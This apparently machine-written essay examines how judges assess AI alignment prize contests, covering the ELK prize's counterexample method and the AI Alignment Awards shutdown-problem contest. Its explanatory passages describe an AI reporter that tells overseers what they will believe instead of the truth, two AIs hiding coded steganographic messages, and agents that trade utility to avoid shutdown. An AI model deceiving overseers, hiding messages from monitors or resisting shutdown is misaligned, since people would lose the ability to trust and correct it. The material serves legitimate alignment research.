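# Judging alignment contests when success criteria are contested

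## What judges of a conceptual alignment contest have to decide

AI alignment is research on making advanced AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) defines it more narrowly, as ways to ensure that a future AI smarter than people has goals in line with humanity's. The work ranges from experiments on existing models to mathematics and philosophy, and part of it concerns machines more capable than any that exist. Since 2017, funders and research groups have offered prizes for ideas on that part. Judges usually cannot test such an entry by running it, so they have to evaluate it by reading it.

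A conceptual contest is a contest for arguments, proposals or analyses whose merit no agreed measurement can settle. By contrast, ARC Prize (2024), which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center discussed below, ranked AI programs by their scores on a private test of abstract reasoning. The leading team scored 53.5% and took $25,000, the runner-up scored 40% and took $10,000, and the grand prize went unclaimed. Someone who doubts that the test measures reasoning well still has no reason to doubt who came first, because the scores served as a ground truth, an independent fact against which anyone can check a judgement. Mowshowitz and Slepnev had no ground truth for their contest. They told entrants that the judging would be subjective and that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who funded the prize, would make the final decision.

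### Three disputes that leave judges without a test

Alignment experts disagree about what the problem is, what would count as solving it, and how much partial progress is worth. This makes subjective judging more of a worry, because two competent judges can read the same entry carefully and reach opposite verdicts.

Disagreement about the alignment problem starts with what counts as part of it. Mowshowitz and Slepnev accepted technical, philosophical and strategic work, and when a reader asked about a paper arguing that alignment might be a smaller problem than people thought, they answered that it could qualify. A contest in a neighbouring subject showed the same difficulty more clearly. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* gives first place to an essay by Rudolf Laine, although one of the judges, the philosopher David Manley, questioned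 whether it had identified its subject at all. Laine explained much of wisdom as "amortised optimisation", the use of stored results from past learning in place of a fresh search for an answer. Manley objected that this does little to separate wise judgements from unwise ones, since people who follow inherited customs blindly also draw on stored results.

It is harder to settle what counts as success when the system in question does not exist. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation, offered prizes for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem unsolved "in the worst case". For every training method the Center's researchers had considered, they could describe a concrete, possible situation in which it would fail. They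 granted that such situations might never come up in practice. A researcher who wanted only a method that works on the systems companies are likely to build could therefore accept a proposal that the Center would reject, and neither could examine a finished system to find out who was right.

Nearly all the entries judges see are partial advances, and judges can reasonably disagree about which ones deserve a prize. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano gave one of their first awards to John Maxwell for a post on building friendly AI. In *Announcement* (2018), they wrote that they were not fans of his overall proposal but found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing. That is a defensible reason to award a prize, but a judge who cared mainly about the proposal could just as defensibly have refused one. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, ran a contest on AI forecasts in 2023. In *Announcing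 the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) wrote that the judges sometimes liked an entry for arguing crisply towards a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

### The shutdown problem: open or mostly solved?

All three disputes surfaced in one comment thread in 2022, when AI Alignment Awards announced two contests. One concerned goal misgeneralization, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other concerned the shutdown problem, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 grant to support that contest. Elliott Thornley, who later won the largest prize, stated the shutdown problem as three requirements on an agent (an AI that pursues goals). It must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, it must not try to cause or prevent the button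 being pressed, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. These requirements are hard to satisfy together because an agent that is good at pursuing a goal can usually achieve more of it by staying on.

The organisers took the problem from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three co-authors. Corrigibility is the field's word for an AI's openness to correction, including being shut down. The organisers asked for possible solutions, sharper definitions of the problem and newly identified obstacles, so they were treating the problem as unsolved. Soares also sat on the panel, which made him an agenda owner, a person whose own theory or research programme the contest is about.

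Koen Holtman, who wrote *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), replied that he considered the technical problem "mostly solved by now, even for AGI". He thought the remaining problem was one of policy, namely how to force companies to use the known methods when these hurt profits. He wanted to see essays on that.

Holtman backed the claim with a reading list. The papers typically define corrigibility, or part of it, as a mathematical property, then describe an agent in enough detail to show that it has the property, at least under stated assumptions. In one family of designs the agent is indifferent to shutdown, and in another it stops and asks a supervisor whenever it is unsure. Holtman recommended starting with his own *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). He said that Soares and his co-authors, in the paper behind the contest, had proved only that one approach fails.

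Other readers were not persuaded, for different reasons. One, whom Holtman addressed as Simon, thought Holtman was solving a different problem. Simon saw the core difficulty as making an AI corrigible while it searches for ways to reach a goal, because he believed no AI could go beyond human achievements without such a search. He did not accept a design that avoids this difficulty by not being an agent. Another reader, partway through *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, accepted that Holtman might have solved the mathematical version of the problem, which Soares had failed to solve. The reader wrote that this would be "a big deal" but that it was a solution to a toy problem, and that calling the technical side mostly solved was misleading if that meant knowing how to make a real AGI corrigible.

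Holtman conceded part of this, writing that until someone builds AGI, people can only speculate about how hard it will be to make it corrigible. He remained optimistic, partly because he expected competent regulators to ban certain dangerous designs. He also showed how much the answer depends on what corrigibility means. If it means perfect safety, it is trivial to prove that nobody can provably achieve it, since fallible humans have to build the machine and check the proof. But he estimated little or no extra engineering cost for making 2022 systems corrigible in the 2015 paper's sense.

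This disagreement affects how judges assess entries. A judge who shares Holtman's view will see a new technical proposal as a late addition to a solved problem and may find a policy essay more useful, while one who shares Simon's view will give little credit to a correct proof about the wrong kind of system. Holtman worried about the panel for this reason. He associated Soares and another judge, John Wentworth, with the belief that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and he wondered how more modest proposals would fare. He volunteered to join the panel, and the organisers asked him to email them, but his name is not among the judges they thanked when they announced the results.

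In the same thread, the organisers explained why they used subjective judging. They were replying to two other critics, Sam Bowman and another machine-learning researcher, who had warned that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look suspicious to outsiders. Bowman compared the contest with the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he was helping to run and which had a larger panel and a partly quantifiable rubric (a written list of scoring criteria). The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel were preferable, all else equal. But they thought many core problems in alignment, including corrigibility, were not yet "sufficiently well-operationalized", meaning defined closely enough for precise or quantifiable grading.

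The reply is sound but incomplete. Holtman's proofs depend on exact definitions, and the people who rejected his conclusion were mostly rejecting those definitions. A numerical rubric would have hidden that disagreement without resolving it. Still, organisers who cannot measure success can say which version of the problem their contest is about, and these organisers only partly did so. They required anyone who proposed a solution to explain how it met the core challenges in the 2015 paper and how it might fail. They did not say whether they thought work like Holtman's had already met those challenges, so entrants could not tell whether building on it would be judged as progress or repetition.

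The results, which AI Alignment Awards published in July 2023, did not settle the dispute. Thornley received $16,000 for two theorems and a proposed solution. Roughly, the theorems imply that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, then the more useful the agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. Any agent that accepts shutdown must therefore violate one of the conditions, and Thornley proposed which one. Holtman could accept all of this and still believe that good designs exist.

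Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility result that is short enough to check by hand. He considered two attractive rules for an agent:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility (the average pay-off, weighted by probability).
- If one action pays more than another when shutdown happens, and also pays more when it does not, the agent prefers that action. An agent that follows this rule will not pay to change its chance of shutdown.

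Snyder proved that no agent can always follow both rules without having circular preferences. For example, suppose that actions A and B each carry a 90% chance of shutdown, and C and D a 10% chance. A has a utility of 10 with shutdown and 0 without it. In the same order, the utilities are 1 and 11 for B, 0 and 10 for C, and 11 and 1 for D. Under the first rule, A beats B because its expected utility is 9 against 2, and C beats D by the same margin. Under the second rule, B beats C because its utility is higher both with shutdown (1 against 0) and without it (11 against 10), and D beats A for the same reason. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

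Anyone can check that arithmetic, but it doesn't show how much the result is worth. Soares valued the result as a tool for analysing proposals, since one can ask which rule each proposal gives up and why. Snyder himself noted that a solution remained possible. Thane Ruthenis received the same sum, $11,000, for an entry on goal misgeneralization. Wentworth wrote that the proposal itself "isn't particularly promising" but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Judges have no common unit for establishing that these two contributions are equal.

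People still disagreed after the awards about which property the contest should target. Ryan Carey, who won a prize for earlier work on corrigibility, commented under Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) that corrigibility is not quite the property needed to guarantee safety. He proposed "shutdown instructability" instead, which starts with obeying an instruction to shut down.

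### Eight contests

Three of the eight contests in the table below were about alignment itself: the AI Alignment Prize, the ELK prize and AI Alignment Awards. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds. It drew over 40 entries in the first round, 37 in the second (Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018)), entries from 12 participants in the third (Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018)) and 10 in the last, after which Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed it in *Announcement*. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for the ELK prize and acknowledges "many fuzzy judgment calls" in *ELK prize results*. The Center then had two people, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, and ran the contest mostly to find researchers to hire.

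The other five are comparable cases from outside alignment. In the two worldview contests, entrants forecast when AGI would arrive and how likely people would be to lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe (extinction or a drastic, lasting loss of humanity's prospects) if it arrived by 2070. Each funder rewarded entries for changing or informing its views. The subject is close to alignment, but entrants did not have to propose a way to make AI safe. Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, offered up to $1.5 million for a single entry. Then FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange linked to the fund, filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead added a note that payment was very unlikely. Open Philanthropy (2023) later ran its own version with smaller prizes.

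The AI Impacts competition and Cluelessness Critiques both belong to philosophy. The Future of Life Foundation's competition was about reasoning tools. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) asked entrants for ways to use AI to investigate disputed questions such as the origin of COVID-19, with entries due in July 2026.

| Contest | Year | Entries | Who judged | What won |
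|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 2017–18 | Over 40, then 37, 12 and 10 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev, with Christiano as final judge | 17 prizes for posts and papers, including taxonomies, proofs and research agendas |
| ELK prize | 2022 | 197 | Alignment Research Center | 32 prizes for proposals that survived every counterexample listed so far |
| Future Fund worldview prize | 2022 | Unknown | Planned: the fund's staff, with a panel of expert forecasters as a check | Nothing; the fund collapsed |
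| Open Philanthropy worldviews contest | 2023 | 135 | Anonymous panel of its employees | Six essays, one arguing that financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2022–23 | 118 | Four researchers in a first round, then Soares, Wentworth and Richard Ngo | Seven entries, including Thornley's theorems and Snyder's impossibility result |
| AI Impacts essay competition | 2024 | 90 | Manley, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Linh Chi Nguyen and Bradford Saad | Four top prizes, led by Laine's essays on wisdom, and ten runners-up |
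| Future of Life Foundation competition | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cluelessness Critiques | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

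## Judging by counterexample

The Alignment Research Center judged proposals for the ELK prize by looking for counterexamples, meaning concrete, possible situations in which a proposal would fail. It could not run the proposals, because they concerned AI systems that nobody had built. It published the counterexamples it already had so that entrants could try them on their own ideas before submitting. This method gave the contest something close to a test, although the judges still had to use their discretion at several points.

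### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem with a story. An AI guards a diamond in a vault whose cameras, traps and other machinery are too complicated for the owner to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

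A video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some sequence of actions might put a screen in front of the camera or swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and a person watching would not notice. But the predictor must have taken the trick into account to predict the video correctly. The "latent knowledge" in the problem's name is information like this, which the AI uses but which does not appear in the video.

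An obvious remedy is to add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it stays accurate in cases they cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
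- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

If a screen hides an empty pedestal, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In training, their answers are identical because the trainers use only cases that people judge correctly, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If the trainers make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, which reproduces them. Solving ELK means finding a training method that reliably produces the direct translator anyway.

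*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* calls the vault contrived, but the contrivance helps the judges. They can argue about whether a reporter would lie about a diamond without first agreeing on how advanced AI will work or what it should value.

### How a proposal wins

The Center's researchers treat the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, and the builder says which reporter the method ought to produce there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the method might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail, look for inconsistencies in the breaker's world, or argue that the method would produce the good reporter. If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

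Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for a counterexample. The AI must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. An AI meets the last condition if, for example, it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a fake is in place, but reports that the real diamond is still there. These conditions exclude borderline cases, such as whether minor interference with a camera counts as tampering.

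The breaker's world can be unlikely. In the Center's usual example, the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how they depend on one another. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator would check the points, find the diamond and choose the matching human value. Christiano and colleagues did not think real AI systems would be this tidy, but they argued that a training method should not fail if one were.

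In the contest, the entrants were the builders and the Center was the breaker. In the contest rules, the Alignment Research Center listed nine features that make ELK hard:

- Translating the AI's concepts into human ones can be arbitrarily complex.
- The human's model of the world is simpler than the AI's, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.
- Direct translation can take arbitrarily much computation, because each human concept depends on a sizeable part of the AI's very large model.
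- Simulating a human is easy, and a human questioner cannot think of questions that would make it hard.
- The AI can sometimes predict what people will believe about a question before it works out the true answer.
- Although the AI's model is very large, it has a short description, much as simple physical laws can describe an enormous simulation. That description is simpler than the human's model.
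- Some actions lead to tampering that the AI foresees, while people see nothing suspicious.
- After the tampering, there may be nothing anyone can do to reveal it.
- Some undetectable tampering has no similarity that people could recognise to the detectable kind.

An entry had to work in a world with all nine features, or else show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another. It did not have to solve ELK. It qualified if "the breaker would need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. In practice, this gave the judges four steps:

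1. Check that the proposal is precise enough for someone to implement.
2. Try to break it using only the listed features. If that works, the proposal does not qualify.
3. If it survives, look for a new counterexample and identify the extra assumption that the counterexample needs.
4. Decide whether that assumption is substantial. If it is, the proposal wins at least $5,000.

The list of counterexamples could grow. Before the contest opened to new entries, the Center paid four people for earlier proposals and added the counterexamples that defeated those proposals. If several entrants then sent in a similar idea, the Center could post the idea and a counterexample in the comments under the announcement, and new entries had to survive that counterexample too.

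Entrants could also email a rough outline and ask whether they were on the right track. The Center planned to give one of five answers, ranging from "this qualifies" to "this definitely doesn't qualify", with a middle answer for outlines that might qualify but needed to address a particular issue. After hearing from the Center, at least one entrant, Viteri, resubmitted his entry in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK* with the changes highlighted, as Mark Xu had asked by email.

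### A reporter that is useful for another AI

The most popular family of winning proposals illustrates these steps. It grew out of the simpler idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A designer might try this because the human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hidden its absence, whereas the direct translator gives different answers.

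A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by varying its answers at random. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among all the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best proposals of this kind a $1,000 honourable mention instead of a prize.

Entrants improved on the idea by rewarding answers that are useful as well as varied. They added a second AI that uses the reporter's answers to do a task, usually guessing the predictor's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally. The reporter earns a reward when the second AI does well. Honest answers should help, because they describe in a simple form what the predictor has worked out. Random stories should help much less if the second AI has limited computing power, because it may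 be very hard to work backwards from a story to the internal state that produced it.

This version fails because the reporter can send the second AI coded messages. For example, "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "on the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing to a person, but the two AIs could use them to stand for different numbers. The reporter can also choose its "yes" or "no" answers to questions people cannot settle so that they spell out a code. Such a code is easy to compute and can usually carry more information than honest answers. Hiding messages this way is called steganography. The Center believed channels like these are essentially always available, so assuming they exist added nothing substantial. Proposals with this weakness also received only an honourable mention.

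Some entrants anticipated the problem and addressed it in two ways. They stopped the reporter from varying its wording, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers to each question. They also required its answers to be consistent with each other, so that it could not make up each one separately.

The reporter can break the repaired version only by hiding its code in the choice of a whole consistent story. For example, it could use details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. An entrant can block that example by excluding irrelevant questions. But when tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering took place, and the reporter could use those. The Center was not sure a reporter could do this efficiently in general, but it could imagine cases where one could, and it used those as its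 counterexample. It regarded this as a substantial extra assumption, so these proposals won prizes.

Both versions eventually failed. The Center's opinion of how much the breaker had to assume decided whether a proposal received a prize or an honourable mention. That opinion mattered a great deal because the results list 15 individuals and one team of three with proposals in this family, more than in all the other families combined.

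The strategy credited to Sam Marks gives a clearer example of a new assumption. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up unseen between two frames. Little has changed in the vault since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe. A designer could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes.

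The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers jump all the time, and a human simulator might be the smoother of the two. The counterexample has nothing to do with the listed features, and it is easy to see what the breaker had to add. Marks won $20,000, the largest award in the Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

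### When is a counterexample new?

Another family of proposals showed that the central rule was less exact than it looked. These entrants noticed that the two reporters need different parts of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs information about what the camera shows, while the direct translator needs intermediate results about what is really happening. One proposal was to penalise a reporter for every activation it reads. Another was to have a separate model try to reconstruct the video from the same activations, and to penalise the reporter if that model succeeds.

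The original report already had a counterexample to a similar penalty. Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true, and in those cases a reporter that can choose which activations to read will be dishonest. The counterexample to the reconstruction version is that the activations revealing a person's belief may sometimes receive a lower penalty than those revealing the truth. The Alignment Research Center wrote that the two counterexamples had "identical structure" but were not technically the same, which made it ambiguous whether proposals of this kind deserved a prize.

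The rule is ambiguous because "something new about the test case" has no definite meaning until someone decides how broadly to read each listed counterexample. The breaker has assumed something new on a narrow reading, because the penalty measures something different, but not on a broad one, because in both cases the human's belief is easier to find than the truth.

The Center told entrants that a good general strategy for the breaker is to look for cases where "you get what you train for", meaning that the model does whatever scores best, honest or not. On the broadest reading, this pattern would itself count as a listed counterexample, which would exclude almost every proposal because few could require a new one. On the narrowest reading, an entrant could qualify by changing an unimportant detail of a proposal that the Center had already broken.

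The Center was lucky that most proposals in this family had other ingredients, which required a more complex counterexample. Organisers who use this method should decide in advance how broadly each counterexample applies. They could publish each counterexample with one variation that it also defeats and one change large enough to escape it.

### What the method can settle

The main advantage of judging by counterexample is that people outside the panel can check the judges' reasons. In its results, the Center explains the main families of proposals, covering about 90% of the submissions, and describes how each fails. An entrant who disagrees can point to the step that seems wrong. That is much harder when a judge's stated reason is that an idea was interesting or showed a strong grasp of the problem.

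Entrants can also do some of the judging themselves. One researcher with a strong technical background reported spending about five hours studying the report, then one hour writing a proposal and a counterexample to it. The Center encouraged this by offering prizes for proposals that came with new counterexamples. An entrant could submit a broad, vague idea and win by showing why every version of it would fail.

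The method shows only that failure is possible, which is a serious limitation for anyone who cares about the systems likely to be built. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explicitly does not estimate how probable the failures are. This limitation mattered in a discussion after the contest, where some entrants had proposed to detect a human simulator by checking whether its inner workings would help another model predict human behaviour. The Center answered that a human simulator could be scrambled until its workings were no help to anyone. As an extreme illustration, it cited indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for scrambling programs.

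One reader objected that this kind of scrambling takes an absurd amount of computation. In a 2017 attempt, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes. The Center replied that scrambling multiplies the computation by a constant factor, whereas the contest allowed honest translation to require more computation than human simulation by any factor. The reader accepted that this was enough for a counterexample under the contest's rules, but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice, because a neural network could learn to read anything that another network can write and read.

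Both positions are reasonable because they suit different goals. Christiano and colleagues focused on the worst case for two reasons. They feared that methods that work on today's systems could stop working soon after AI becomes better than people at important tasks, leaving little time to find new ones. They also thought that simple imaginary cases would let them make progress without waiting for experiments. These are good reasons for a research group to take on the harder problem. An organiser who wants methods for the next generation of products would need a different rule, perhaps one that requires the breaker to argue that a failure is likely.

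The results also depend on what the breaker may assume, including how much computation a strategy would need. In one strategy from the report, AI assistants teach people enough science to recognise tampering that they would otherwise miss. The breaker answers that training such assistants might take far more computation than training the AI that guards the vault. Christiano and colleagues compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. This objection defeats the strategy only because they wanted a solution that needs little more computation than an unsafe system. A judge who would accept a large increase in computation would need another reason to reject the strategy.

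Judging by counterexample also does little to rank the proposals that survive. In the first round, the Alignment Research Center awarded Marks $20,000, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov $10,000 and Maria Shakhova $5,000. The published counterexamples show how these families of proposals fail, but not why one proposal earned four times as much as another. The rules left the amounts to the judges' sense of how promising and how new an idea was. The Center also warned that the lack of a prize did not consistently indicate a proposal's value, since many interesting submissions did not meet the condition for winning.

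Finally, a growing list of counterexamples makes the contest harder for people who enter late. A proposal that would have won one week could fail the next because the Center had posted a counterexample to it. That makes sense if the prize rewards additions to what is publicly known, but it is unfair if the aim is to identify talented people, because some of them will hear about the contest late.

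The Center reduced this problem, perhaps unintentionally. It judged the 30 proposals that 25 people had submitted before 14 January, but held back its summaries and counterexamples until after the final deadline of 15 February. Later entrants therefore didn't have to answer the first round's counterexamples, though they also couldn't learn from them. The Center was surprised by how many entrants converged on the same approaches, and publishing earlier might have kept some of them from duplicating work.

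### Two entrants who disagreed

Two disputes show what happens when an entrant thinks the breaker is wrong. One concerned "predict hypothetical sensors", a proposal to train a model to predict, from a description of a sensor, what the sensor would show. A person could then look at predicted readings from many sensors that nobody had installed, in the hope that one would reveal tampering.

The Alignment Research Center had two objections. First, the training data would come only from real sensors, so a model asked about an imaginary one might conclude only that someone had typed a strange description, and make a useless prediction. Second, some tampering might fool every possible sensor. The AI could secretly build tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with imitations. If someone broke an imitation egg, the machines could produce the sound of the shell cracking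 and quickly make a yolk.

One of the early prize winners published a rebuttal. To deal with imaginary sensors, the entrant suggested having another AI write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor. The model would then predict what happens when someone follows them, so the sensor would exist in the predicted world. The entrant also could not think of a case in which the tiny machines would all become active before any small sensor detected them, and wrote that anyone who disagreed should give a specific example.

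The rebuttal's suggestion about instructions is stronger than its demand for a specific example. The suggestion is a legitimate move for a builder because it changes the proposal so that the objection may no longer apply. The demand reverses the burden of proof, because the Alignment Research Center had said that the builder must show that a given failure is impossible. The Center's list also already included tampering that nothing could reveal afterwards. When the Center later discussed proposals to add or strengthen sensors, it said it was generally interested in situations where nobody can prevent tampering with the sensors. The contest's assumptions therefore settled much of the argument, though the entrant might still be right about what sensors could detect in the real world.

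The other dispute concerned a proposal that the Center had put in the "useful for another AI" family. The proposal was to train a model to generate the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer. To answer a new question, the system would look for the answer that made the actual internal state most probable. The entrant, who had won a prize for a different idea, argued that coded messages did not defeat the proposal, because the training did not reward informative answers and so hiding a code in them would gain nothing.

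The Center first replied with a simple version of the proposal and explained how it would fail. After several more messages, the Center's researcher realised he had been looking at a different submission by the same entrant. He then agreed the approach seemed more promising than the versions that coded messages defeat. He suggested another possible counterexample, modelled on one from the original report, but admitted he had not yet worked it out formally. The entrant disputed that one too.

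This exchange is evidence both for and against the method. The entrant could challenge the verdict because the Center had published a specific reason for it, and the discussion clarified the proposal. But the Center had already made its awards and, for lack of time, did not plan to correct mistakes. An organiser could avoid this by sending each leading entrant the proposed counterexample before the awards and allowing one short reply. The reply would only have to show whether the judges had attacked the proposal the entrant meant, not whether the proposal works.

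### An impossibility theorem as a test

In his winning entry to the AI Alignment Awards, Maximilian Snyder proved that two rules for an agent's choices are incompatible. The first, an expected-utility rule, covers choices between actions with the same chance of shutdown. The second, an indifference rule, stops the agent from giving anything up to change that chance. Snyder suggested using the proof to quickly find weaknesses in proposed solutions.

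A judge can do this by asking how a proposed agent would choose among the four actions in his example. The table repeats their pay-offs and adds the scores that two simple agents would give them. One maximises ordinary expected utility. The other, invented here for illustration, always treats the chance of shutdown as 50%, whatever the real chance is.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility with shutdown | Utility without shutdown | Ordinary expected utility | Score if the agent assumes a 50% chance |
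|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The ordinary agent prefers C to B, even though C gives it one unit less utility whether or not shutdown happens. It is giving up utility to cut its chance of shutdown from 90% to 10%. This breaks the indifference rule in exactly the way that people working on the shutdown problem worry about.

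The agent that assumes a 50% chance of shutdown gives up nothing to avoid it, and correctly prefers B to C. But it also prefers B to A, even though shutdown is 90% likely under both actions and A yields ten times as much if shutdown happens. By ignoring the real probability of shutdown, the agent makes a very bad bet and breaks the expected-utility rule. Anyone proposing this design would have to explain why such bets would not make the agent useless or dangerous.

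Elliott Thornley's proposal in the same contest takes a different approach. He wanted agents to have no preference between certain options, even after one of them improves slightly. Such an agent can avoid the circle because it lacks at least one of the four preferences that form it. A judge would then ask which preference is missing and what the agent would do when it faced that choice.

An entrant cannot avoid the test by giving the agent a different goal, because Snyder showed that one can construct a similar problem for any nontrivial utility function.

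A theorem has some advantages over a list of counterexamples as a judging tool. Judges don't have to decide whether the breaker's world is plausible or whether an assumption is new, and they apply the same test to every entrant. But the theorem can't reject a proposal by itself, because every coherent agent breaks at least one of the rules and judges may disagree about how much that matters. The test also works only on proposals that say clearly what the agent prefers, so judges couldn't apply it to entries that offer a new way of thinking about the problem, as several winners of AI Alignment Awards did.

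## Scoring entries with a panel and a rubric

A contest that accepts definitions, new framings and unfinished proposals needs a way to compare them, and neither a theorem nor a list of counterexamples provides one. Organisers usually appoint several judges and give them a rubric, so that every judge considers the same questions and entrants can see those questions in advance. The judges still have to use their own judgement to answer them, and someone has to decide how much weight each answer gets.

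### From criteria to a cut-off

The official rules that AI Alignment Awards had online when it launched its contests in 2022 set out a typical procedure. They gave judges three criteria with weights:

- the entrant's understanding of one or more core problems behind the question (25%)
- the entrant's ability to explain how the proposal addresses such a problem "or otherwise advances the science of AI alignment" (50%)
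- the entrant's ability to explain the proposal's significant limitations, if it has any (25%)

Under these rules, the judging would go as follows:

1. About ten undergraduate and graduate students score every entry on the three criteria. They use blind grading, which means that they don't know who wrote what.
2. Each score counts in proportion to its weight, and the sum is the entry's total out of 100.
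3. Every entry with a total of 85 or more passes this screening round.
4. About five senior researchers and directors of alignment organisations grade the remaining entries, again blind and by the same criteria.
5. The entries with the highest totals win, with at least three winners for each of the two questions.

A cut at 85 is stricter than it looks because it sets a minimum for each criterion. Even with full marks on the other two criteria, an entry needs at least 70 out of 100 for its proposal, and at least 40 each for understanding and limitations. If the author ignores the proposal's weaknesses, the entry scores at most 75 and is eliminated, however good the proposal is. Organisers may well want to exclude such an entry, but they should work out these minimums before they choose the mark.

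A fixed pass mark also makes the number of entries that advance depend on how generous the graders are. The rules promised at least $1,000 to every entry that passed, until the total reached $500,000, so lenient student graders could have cost the contest a lot of money. Strict ones could have sent the senior judges fewer entries than there were prizes. An organiser can avoid both problems by advancing a set number of entries, though this will include some weak ones if too few entries are good.

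A panel can also discuss the entries before it decides. The judges of the 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy did so at length. AI Impacts reported that, after these discussions, the judges agreed more on which four entries were best than on how to rank them. The organisers then set the four top prizes according to the judges' average views.

### What AI Alignment Awards published and what it did

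The 25/50/25 weights don't show how AI Alignment Awards chose its winners. A reader named Lawrence noticed that the official rules differed from the contest's website on entry length, the deadline, the judges and the number of entries allowed per person. The organisers replied that they had posted an old version of the rules by accident. They replaced it and told entrants to trust the website.

In their corrections, they did not mention the weights, the blind grading or the mark of 85, although they told another reader that entries would have to clear "a certain cutoff". When AI Alignment Awards announced the winners, it named the judges of both rounds and published a signed comment on each winning entry, but no scores.

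| | Old official rules | Organisers' corrections | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 1,000 words | 500 words, with longer versions from promising entrants | Summaries, several with papers attached |
| First-round judges | About ten students | Students, if many entries arrived | Thomas Larsen, Lauro Langosco, David Udell and Peter Barnett |
| Final judges | About five senior researchers and directors | Senior judges such as Richard Ngo, Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth | Soares, Ngo and Wentworth |
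| Scoring | 25/50/25, blind, cut at 85 | A cut-off, with no number | No scores |

The mix-up did some damage. Koen Holtman, who had disputed whether the shutdown problem was still open, concluded from the rules that this was an essay contest judged by students, and that calling it a research contest might offend researchers. The organisers explained that the short essay was meant to save entrants time by giving people with good ideas feedback before they spent weeks on mathematics or experiments. Holtman said this explanation made the contest look "less weird" and advised them to put it on the front page.

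Blind grading would have been hard in any case. The organisers let people submit work they were also sending to conferences and journals, and a judge who follows the field may recognise such a paper. Cotton-Barratt's rules for the AI Impacts competition were more cautious.

### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose two people enter a contest on the shutdown problem. One submits a diagnosis that explains exactly why a whole class of methods fails and openly states what it leaves unresolved, but offers little to replace those methods. The other submits a method with every training step worked out, but shows less understanding of the problem and of how the method might fail. The scores below are invented.

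| Entry | Understanding | Proposal | Limitations | Total at 25/50/25 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 96 | 72 | 96 | 84 | 88 |
| Method | 76 | 96 | 76 | 86 | 82.7 |

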